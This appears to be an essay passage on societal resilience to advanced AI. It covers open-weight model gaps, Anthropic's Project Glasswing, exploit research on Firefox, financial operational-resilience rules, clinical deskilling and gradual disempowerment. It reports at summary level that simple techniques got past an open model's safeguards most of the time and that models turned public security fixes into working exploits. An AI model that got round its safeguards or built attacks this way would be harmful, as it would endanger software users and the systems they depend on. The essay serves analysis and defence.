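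Developers and governments can close the gap by learning faster or deciding more slowly. Evaluators with employee-level access inside a company could shorten the wait for evidence. Speed limits would lengthen the interval between decisions, though Anthropic's 14 days are only an eighth of the time between METR's cut-off date and its published review. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

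### Incentives of companies and agencies

Candour can harm AI companies, as it can resource agencies, in their case because published evidence may help competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that, however long the company's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". People in both fields also often know what to do but balk at the cost. The Bureau of Reclamation knew that cold water stopped the bass from spawning, and Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

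But agencies failed mainly because they would not experiment, whereas AI companies experiment constantly. Because the market rewards new models, these companies are more likely to change too much at once, before learning from the last change. Agencies also lacked money for monitoring, but the leading AI companies have it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

Competition may also push towards caution. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Recruits who join Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on news of the pause. This suggests investors do not always punish delay, although one day's share price is weak evidence, and a pause may seem less damaging while the company's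 models are among the best available. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial loss in such a close race. He had already warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom.

The two also differ in whether an outsider can overrule a decision. A judge could strike down the plan for the delta smelt because Congress had set a standard the agency had to meet. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must approve changes to the policy, and a reviewer such as METR can publish a disagreement, but the policy gives no outsider the power to stop a release.

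## Keeping society working once AI capabilities have spread

A developer can roll back a hosted model, but everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it and pass copies on. They also don't have to switch to a safer version released later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

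Since nobody can recall a released model, the only way to limit its total harm is to reduce the harm it can do each day, by strengthening whatever people might use it against. This is easier in software than in biology. A model can find only so many flaws in a given program, and once the owners have fixed them, existing copies of the model are less dangerous. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way, so a model that helps someone make a pathogen stays dangerous until there are adequate vaccines or controls on materials.

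The same permanence can protect users. According to The Decoder, one benefit of open-weight models is that providers can't change or shut them down. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o overnight in August 2025 would have kept it if they had held the weights.

### How much time the gap allows

The most capable models are available only as hosted services, and open-weight models catch up with them some months later. The rest of society has roughly that long to prepare for a dangerous ability before it can no longer be withdrawn.

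*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking and other cyber abilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which matched the scores of hosted models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found two earlier open models level with hosted models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures can't show whether the gap has since widened.

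The gap is probably shorter for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. For the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model followed. The 64-day figure is the better guide to preparation time, since a capability spreads on the day its weights are released.

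These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them, but not the public, more warning. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, which would make open models look closer than they are.

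Even the longer estimates leave little time for repairs. People who find a software flaw conventionally give its owner 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Six or seven months is about two such periods, and 64 days is less than one. Training more security staff or passing a law usually takes longer still.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for the measures society can take after a capability has spread, and one of them summarised it in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. The framework traces the chain of events from the development of a dangerous capability to its final effects on the world. Adaptation acts late in this chain, in three ways. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence keeps a harmful use from causing initial damage, and remedy limits the consequences afterwards.

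The paper's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message tailored to one victim, often to steal a password. Suppose a new model can write and send such messages almost unaided. For avoidance, police can enforce fraud laws visibly and get better at tracing offenders. For defence, email companies can improve their spam filters and public campaigns can make people warier. For remedy, insurance or compensation schemes can repay some or all of victims' losses.

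AI can also help with defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how a bank used one of the company's models to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

The effects of these measures multiply, so each can be modest. Suppose the model lets criminals make ten times as many attempts. If enforcement halves the attempts, filters and warier readers cut the success rate to a third, and banks recover 40 per cent of the stolen money, total losses stay the same as before (10 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 1). A single measure would have to stop nine-tenths of the harm to do as well. Insurance doesn't reduce total losses, because it only moves them from the victims to everyone who pays premiums.

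Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out on a large enough scale. Institutions assess risks by testing new models and watching the effects of those already in use. Choosing a response may mean inventing one, such as software that repairs flaws automatically.

This resembles adaptive management without the rival hypotheses that Johnson and Pine consider essential. Fraud would be a good area for a proper test, since a bank could send warnings to randomly chosen customers and compare their losses with those of other customers.

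The essay's best evidence that societies can adapt in this way is the history of the car. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and less tolerance of drink-driving. But cars had been killing people for decades by then. Seat belts and crumple zones are also changes to the car itself, so they are more like safeguards built into a model than adaptation outside it.

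### Where this resilience is about return

Holling's ecological resilience is the size of shock a system can absorb as it stands. Bernardi and colleagues use resilience to mean institutions' ability to keep changing, which is closer to Woods's sustained adaptability. A country can have much of one and little of the other. Spare hospital beds and paper records might carry it through one large shock even if its government learned nothing, while a government that adapts quickly but has no spare capacity might not have time to adapt.

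Remedy is the part of the framework most plainly about returning to an earlier state. Repayment puts a victim back where they were, and the natural way to judge it is how soon the money arrives. Repairing a computer after a break-in is similar.

Helping individuals recover can also increase the disturbance that the whole system can absorb. Customers who expect to be repaid will probably keep banking online through a wave of fraud. If banks repaid nobody, so many customers might go back to cash and branches that online banking would shrink, and it might not recover when the fraud stopped. The size of the wave needed to cause this shift is a measure of the payment system's ecological resilience, and compensation increases it. Avoidance fits neither of Holling's meanings of resilience because it reduces the disturbance itself, as keeping fertiliser out of a lake does.

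The framework is weaker when nobody notices a problem that needs repair, for example when a service keeps running but gives wrong results. Remedy is also possible only if the harm leaves someone able to provide it.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience one of their main defences against the misuse of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They returned to it in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that replied to the writer Derek Thompson. They argue against the alternative, nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, such as by licensing models or restricting open weights.

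They first argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that nuclear inspectors can monitor. The basic techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government serious about stopping the spread would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan compare such restrictions with the American government's attempts to limit encryption software, which it later abandoned and which would have obstructed online banking and shopping.

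They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied on restriction would be unprepared, and "the damage will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". This is close to Holling's argument about spraying the budworm and has the same weak point, since it assumes that people will neglect to prepare while they are protected. A government could restrict a model for a few months and use the time to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, because they think that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time.

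Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence mostly from computer security. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede the change was painful, with 15-year-olds able to knock major websites offline for a while. They also think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at risk now.

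Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, but by their account he is much more pessimistic about safety. He argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities emerge in ways even developers don't foresee, and that this can justify stopping companies from releasing products. They reply that he doesn't say how far the restrictions should go. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't answer his point that AI's abilities can be unexpected. Defenders could learn from many worms and phishing attacks that did survivable damage, but a new kind of attack might not give them that chance.

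In biology, the two positions are closer than they sound. Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials, and they count these measures as resilience. The measures are also a form of nonproliferation, applied to the laboratory instead of the AI model because the laboratory has physical materials to control.

Bengio and colleagues recommend combining prevention with resilience. In July 2026 they added societal resilience as a fourth area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was insufficient. For open-weight models, they also want developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the safeguard users find hardest to remove. Developers can only do this before release, and some evidently add little protection. The Next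 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise the most awkward problem for their position, which is that governments have an "underwhelming" record on resilience. Resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools, utilities and companies to act on warnings, and they doubt that the American government is good at this. Even on auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides support, they had seen no concrete federal action. Their preferred policy therefore depends on an ability they doubt the government has. Restricting a handful of companies takes far fewer decisions, which helps explain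 why it is tempting. They answer that restriction gains a few months at best and that governments will need the ability anyway.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has tried to use a few months of restricted access to make software more resilient. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it publicly, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a comparable tool.

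Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

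Finding flaws turned out to be easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical in severity. How repairs went depended on whose software it was. The first two rows of the table come from Anthropic, the third from its public dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the last from a count by the security company VulnCheck in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

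| Software | Flaws | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Firefox browser, version 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws reported by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source projects, all flaws reported by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| All of Anthropic's reported findings by 9 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Mozilla's engineers could fix their own browser and send the update to its users, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers. These projects took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies scanning their own code with a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

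In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of open-source fixes: the 90-day period had barely begun, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. By 20 August, the 90-day period had ended for every flaw reported by the time of that statement. Yet VulnCheck found that since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes.

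The ratio of 217 to 37,966 probably makes the project look worse than it was. The larger figure includes about 1,650 duplicates, presumably many reports that maintainers had only just received, and perhaps many findings that needed no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. The total also seems to leave out much of the partners' work, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. Even so, the organisations that benefited most from the head start were those that already had the engineers to use it.

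### What happened when others caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this kind within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, found that this model, too, could build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never succeeded against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the American government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. The first 50 partners therefore had a head start of four to five months, and those who joined in June had three at most.

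Firefox, the project's clearest success, provides the best evidence of how much that time was worth. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the update reaches people's computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study those fixes and attack the version that people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome failed. They reported another flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

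The experiments used an offline copy, so they harmed no users. They still show a weakness of repair as a defence, because each published fix points attackers to a flaw they can use until everyone has updated. A project that finds hundreds of flaws therefore gives attackers hundreds of leads. Both browsers now issue updates every week, but the attacks took less than two days to build. Here the speed of return, Holling's engineering resilience, determines how large an attack the system can withstand. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deploy them and to shorten the time before release.

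Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and he saw little public sign of new harm. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how the industry works. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards harm. The rise in disclosures is also ambiguous, because defenders finding and reporting more flaws would cause it too.

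At least three things could explain why there had been no catastrophe by the end of October. The head start may have worked, the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, or attackers may have been slow to use the new models. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and identified only two that anyone had exploited in real attacks. Owners may have repaired the flaws in time, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

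Comparing partners with similar organisations outside the project could help to separate these explanations, but no such comparison seems to exist. If the head start mattered, attackers should succeed less often against the partners' software than against the others'. The comparison would be complicated because Anthropic chose partners for their importance, and important targets attract more attacks.

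### Measuring and paying for preparedness

Governments have few ways to assess how prepared their countries are, and Gandhi and colleagues designed their framework to help them do so. It groups indicators under vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and applies them to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks. Vulnerability includes how much a country relies on digital services and how many of its people are very poor. Coping capacity covers what would help immediately after an attack, such as emergency services, stocks of medicine and how quickly people install security updates. Adaptive capacity covers slower changes, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

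A trial assessment of Australia using public data pointed to some useful improvements, including larger health stockpiles, screening of purchases that could serve chemical or biological weapons, and better security practice across government. It didn't include an overall score, and it couldn't establish whether Australia was prepared enough, because there was no agreed standard and there were no other countries to compare it with. Many of the sources were international rankings, which can place a country above its neighbours without showing that any of them is safe. The assessment found no cybersecurity index with usable detail.

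An inventory of this kind doesn't measure ecological resilience, because it lists what a country has without showing how large a shock it could absorb. The Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues found useful for biological risks, ranked the United States first in 2019, but the country then had a higher covid death rate than most other rich countries. Stockpiles and plans help only if people use them well, which is hard to capture in an index.

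Kapoor and Narayanan suggest AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a school, hospital or power grid to find its weaknesses. This comes closer to a direct measurement of resilience, because testers could gradually strengthen the attack and record when services began to fail. They would have to use copies of these systems or take great care, since finding a working hospital's limit means making its services fail.

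Funding for resilience is starting to appear, though much of it comes from AI companies and affiliated organisations. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to be shared between health research and technical work on AI resilience. Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers deal with bug reports. OpenAI also has a cybersecurity grant programme. Kapoor and Narayanan call that programme and Glasswing important but insufficient. As an example of government action, they pointed in May to a letter in which members of Congress asked federal agencies to coordinate better on cyber risks. The Singapore Consensus lists faster repair of critical infrastructure and shared reporting of serious attacks as research priorities, but doesn't fund them.

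None of these programmes has yet produced good evidence that it reduces harm. The Glasswing figures suggest that paying for more of maintainers' time would help, because that time is scarcer than knowledge of flaws. A foundation could test this fairly cheaply by paying for extra maintainers at a random half of the open-source projects that ask for help, then comparing how quickly fixes from the two groups reached users.

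## When the condition that persists is a harmful one

Programmes for societal resilience try to keep essential services running, which helps people only if the services still meet their needs. Ecological resilience does not measure whether a system is worth keeping. A lake's murky state can have a wider basin of attraction than its clear state, and a manager who cared only about ecological resilience would then have to prefer the murky water.

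### Resilience of what, to what

Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argued in *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* that nobody can measure resilience without first specifying the state and the disturbance. Lake managers try to increase the resilience of a clear state and reduce that of a murky one. They contrasted resilience with sustainability, which includes a preference about which states are desirable, and noted that dictatorships can be highly resilient.

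Feedbacks keep an entrenched autocracy in place, much as they do the murky lake. State revenue pays the police, the police deter opposition, and without an opposition nobody can take the revenue away. The regime's engineering resilience would be how quickly the streets become quiet again after a protest. Its ecological resilience would be how large a protest, army mutiny or economic slump it could survive. Most of its citizens would be better off if both were low.

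The answer also depends on the period and the place. Carpenter and colleagues gave the example of iron axes, which probably helped early farming societies persist by letting people clear more forest and grow more food. Once too little forest remained, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil. Levees protect a riverside town but can worsen flooding downstream.

Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, wrote that resilience "is not always a good thing". They broke it down into the width of the basin (the range of states from which a system tends to return to the same condition), how hard it is to move the system within the basin, how close the system already is to the edge, and the influence of larger and smaller systems. Someone trying to end a harmful condition can act on each of these to make it less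 resilient. Chemically binding the phosphorus in a murky lake pushes the lake out of the murky basin but leaves the basin as wide as before. Changing how people farm, so that the soil holds less phosphorus, shrinks the basin itself. This is slower, but a lake cleared this way is less likely to turn murky again.

### Leaving a regime on purpose

Walker and colleagues use "transformability" only for deliberately creating a fundamentally new system when the existing one has become untenable. They call moving a lake from its murky state to its clear one "adaptability", because the existing system already allows both states.

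Walker and colleagues' main example is the dry rangeland of southeastern Zimbabwe. After decades of cattle ranching, the vegetation had become worse for livestock and the terms of trade for ranchers had declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s prompted many ranchers to give up cattle. They took down their fences and merged their land into a few wildlife conservancies, which they ran jointly for tourism and hunting. The number of cattle no longer measured how well the land was doing, because people had found another way to live from it. Walker and colleagues also list Zimbabwe among the places where an autocratic national government later reversed a local transformation, so the resilience of the larger system undid the change in the smaller one.

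This is one case, and a drought started it, so it is better evidence that a crisis can open a way out than that people can plan one. Walker and colleagues say they are speculating when they suggest that varied skills, trust and strong institutions help people to transform. They also expect a tension between protecting a good arrangement against shocks and staying able to abandon it.

Brian Walker argued in *What Is Resilience?* (Common Dreams, 2013) that some parts of a system may have to transform so that the whole can last. Australia's Murray-Darling basin has too little water for every farming district to continue as before, so some districts must do something else if the region is to keep farming. He complained that government money too often helps people avoid change, citing the bailouts of large banks.

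Whether a regime is harmful is a political judgement, and the people who benefit from it will usually disagree. The Stockholm Resilience Centre cites fossil fuel economies, where powerful groups with an interest in the status quo resist change. Ecologists can estimate how hard such a system would be to shift, but have no special authority on whether to shift it.

### A service that runs but gives wrong answers

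The same dispute arises over whether a service is functioning. British financial regulators answer it fairly exactly with an impact tolerance, which is the most that a firm's important service, such as payments, can be disrupted before the disruption endangers the firm, its customers or the financial system.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, requires every impact tolerance to include a length of time. A bank might decide, for example, that customers must never be without payments for more than 24 hours. The bank can also use other measures where appropriate, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions. It must assume that a disruption will happen, whatever its cause or likelihood, and consider how much it could tolerate from a single disruption. It must also show that it could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario.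 The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed similar duties since January 2025, including testing, incident reporting and oversight of technology suppliers.

Like Holling's safe-fail design, these rules are designed for systems that will fail. But they mostly measure how long a service is down, so they are best at catching failures that stop the service.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a lender that uses an AI model to decide who gets credit and gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time, but its scores fit the new customers less and less well. Because no outage occurs, the lender never breaches the time limit set by its tolerance, even though the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong".

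Suppose the model predicts that 4 per cent of approved borrowers will default, which is correct for the lender's existing customers. Approved borrowers in the new group default at a rate of 10 per cent, but the model still predicts 4 per cent for them. If the new group's share of lending grows by five percentage points a quarter, the true default rate on new loans is 5.2 per cent after one year and 6.4 per cent after two. If defaults take a year to appear, the lender discovers the 5.2 per cent rate only at the end of the second year. Rolling back the model would not help, because it has not changed.

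Shelby's criticism is sound, though it slightly overstates what the rules miss. The PRA warns that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm can't be sure that its data are intact. The Financial Conduct Authority's equivalent rules, *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, tell firms to consider corrupted or manipulated data among their test scenarios. In the credit example, however, every record is accurate, and the rules allow but don't require a lender to set a limit on wrong decisions.

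Shelby proposes adding correctness to the tolerance. A firm would monitor whether its applicants still resemble those the model learned from, and regularly test the model on cases with known answers. It would also set in advance the error rate at which it would treat the service as failed and switch to something else. This would probably work for a model the firm runs itself, but Shelby acknowledges that it is harder when a supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

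Many firms are in that position. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some results from a Bank of England and FCA survey of about 100 firms. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The sample is small, and the firms were describing themselves, which if anything probably overstates their understanding.

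According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England's 2027 resilience test will include advanced AI as a source of sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. A scenario in which services keep running while the AI's answers slowly get worse would test a different kind of failure.

Adding correctness still leaves open who decides what counts as correct. The lender will notice loans that go bad because it loses money on them, but if the model wrongly turns down reliable applicants, the lender gets no repayment record that would reveal the mistake. An applicant who can't get a mortgage would say the service had failed, while the lender, going by its own figures, would think it was working well. A regulator can require lenders to approve a small random sample of rejected applicants and see how many repay, but someone has to be willing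 to pay for the test.

### Losing the ability to do without AI

When an AI service fails, the usual plan is for people to take over. Shelby calls this fallback "fictional" if the people are no longer there or have forgotten how to do the work. In one of the paper's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions. The firm can cope without the assistant while its contact centre is fully staffed, but the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut staff. If the assistant takes over 70 per cent of the questions and the firm cuts staff to match, an outage leaves the remaining staff with more than three times their normal load.

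Skill is a slow variable, like the phosphorus in lake mud. It can decline for years before a failure exposes the loss. The Stockholm Resilience Centre observes that capacities people don't use tend to fade, because short-term efficiency usually takes priority over preparation.

The best-known evidence for this in medicine is a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the same doctors still did some examinations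 without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the software was introduced.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggested that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive without them.

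Critics pointed out that the researchers had not randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The workload, for example, rose by 74 per cent between the earlier and later periods, to 1,382 examinations, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could lose a habit of attention that quickly.

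The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, yet the doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their detection without the software had fallen so far that the software made up for only part of the loss. But the same pattern would appear if workload or the mix of patients had reduced detection in every examination.

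The study is therefore a reason to look for loss of skill, but only moderate evidence that it happened. A stronger trial would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, test them all without it, and then take the software away to see how soon detection recovered. If skill returned within weeks, a hospital could rely on its doctors as a fallback after brief refresher training. If it took years, the hospital would have to schedule regular unassisted work, even though doctors might miss some adenomas during it.

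### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about dependence from single skills to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their future through a series of changes that each look reasonable, even if no AI system tries to take control.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and campaign, and partly because these systems can't run without them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

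2. AI could become a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly all these roles. Competition would push companies and countries to use it, since those that refused would fall behind.

3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Votes and other formal controls weaken too, because part of their force comes from people's ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight.

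4. The systems affect one another. Companies that earn their profits from AI can lobby governments and pay for the media that shape opinion, so people can't easily use politics to correct the economy or culture to correct politics.

5. Eventually people would have too little influence left to reverse the process, and might not even be able to secure their basic needs.

Output could keep growing, services could keep running and shocks could do less damage, so the society would be highly resilient by the usual tests. An autocracy that no longer needed human soldiers or taxpayers would also be much harder to dislodge than today's autocracies.

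Steps 1 and 2 are the best supported, since employers already replace workers when machines are cheaper. Step 3 is more doubtful. Retired people produce little and still do well in many democracies, because they vote and own property. But those societies depend on other people's work, so the position of retired people does not show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over many decades, found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not make them more autocratic. This weakens the case for step 3 only somewhat, because even the richest oil state needs people to run its army and offices.

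Another reply is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn people about the drift and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each system do what its operator intends is not enough. A company's faithful AI would serve the company, and a company that held back would still lose business to one that didn't. The disagreement is partly about whether AI will help large groups reach and enforce agreements, and there is little evidence on that yet.

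Narayanan and Kapoor give a third reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades and much human work to become supervising AI, so people would have time to respond. Their argument depends heavily on this slow pace, but slow change can still be harmful, as with the phosphorus that builds up in the mud over decades.

Step 5 is the weakest because the paper gives a mechanism for irreversibility but can't show that a point of no return exists, or where it lies. Ecologists had the same difficulty with thresholds in lakes and forests. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of the economy's income that goes to AI systems instead of people, which would at least show whether the early steps were happening.

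### Whether to adapt to a harmful change

Helping people live with a harmful change may remove the pressure to reverse it. Carpenter and colleagues report that governments repeatedly paid drought subsidies in the dry rangelands of western New South Wales, Australia, and that a lasting wool industry could not have formed there without outside support from the start. The payments helped sheep farming persist on land that might have suited another use better. Similarly, if a government supports workers who lose their jobs to AI, fewer voters may demand limits on AI.

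The reply to this objection is that refusing to adapt leaves people unprotected, and their suffering may not bring about a reversal. For example, withholding help from fraud victims would not take an open-weight model away from criminals who have already downloaded it. The people who lose the most also often have the least power over the decision. The objection is therefore strongest where a reversal is still possible and the people receiving help could bring it about.

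Much depends on who pays for the adaptation. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money to criminals, with the victim's firm and the recipient's firm each paying half. Victims have less reason to campaign for changes, but the firms now have a strong reason to press for them and are better placed to do so. If the government had paid the victims out of general taxation, the cost would have been spread too thinly for anyone to feel it much.

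Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. Suppose a government paid everyone an income out of the profits from AI. That would protect people from poverty, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed anything from them. Refusing the income would leave them poorer and no more powerful. Giving them shares in AI companies would protect them a little better, since a government can cut the payments in its next budget but would have to seize shares. Shareholders would still depend on courts willing to enforce their ownership.

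## Failures that allow no second attempt

An income from AI profits or a share in an AI company protects people only while someone can enforce the arrangement and replace it if it turns out badly. Some irreversible failures still leave people able to do this, but others remove the means to do so or leave no people to do it.

### What remains after an irreversible failure

Sometimes the old state can't be restored even though institutions still work. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that secondary schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even after chatbots clearly harm learning. Similarly, once an open-weight model has spread, the police and the courts still work but can't collect the copies.

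Engineering resilience assumes that the system can return to an earlier equilibrium. After a failure that allows no second attempt, it can't, so preparing for a faster return is useless. Ecological resilience can still apply if people identify the system by what it does. For example, a school that moves essay writing from home to the classroom has changed its routine but still teaches children to write.

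A worse outcome is lock-in, where nobody has any means of leaving a harmful new state. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes two versions. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never develops its technology fully, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further change. In flawed realisation, humanity develops its technology in a way that irreversibly wastes most of what the future could have held. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain might make a regime impossible to overthrow. Gradual disempowerment would also end in lock-in if the last step of that argument is correct.

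A locked-in regime, like an entrenched autocracy, could score well on both of Holling's measures. People who use the measures have to judge whether a regime is worth keeping, and they tend to assume they can revise that judgement later. The ranchers in Zimbabwe could give up cattle because they controlled their land, but people in a locked-in society would have no equivalent choice.

Lock-in is hard to prove. As with the irreversible lakes, one method may reverse a condition that another could not. To show that a society could never recover, someone would have to rule out every other method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Bostrom accepts a similar burden of proof for the collapse of civilisation, and expects that people would eventually rebuild unless something specific prevented it.

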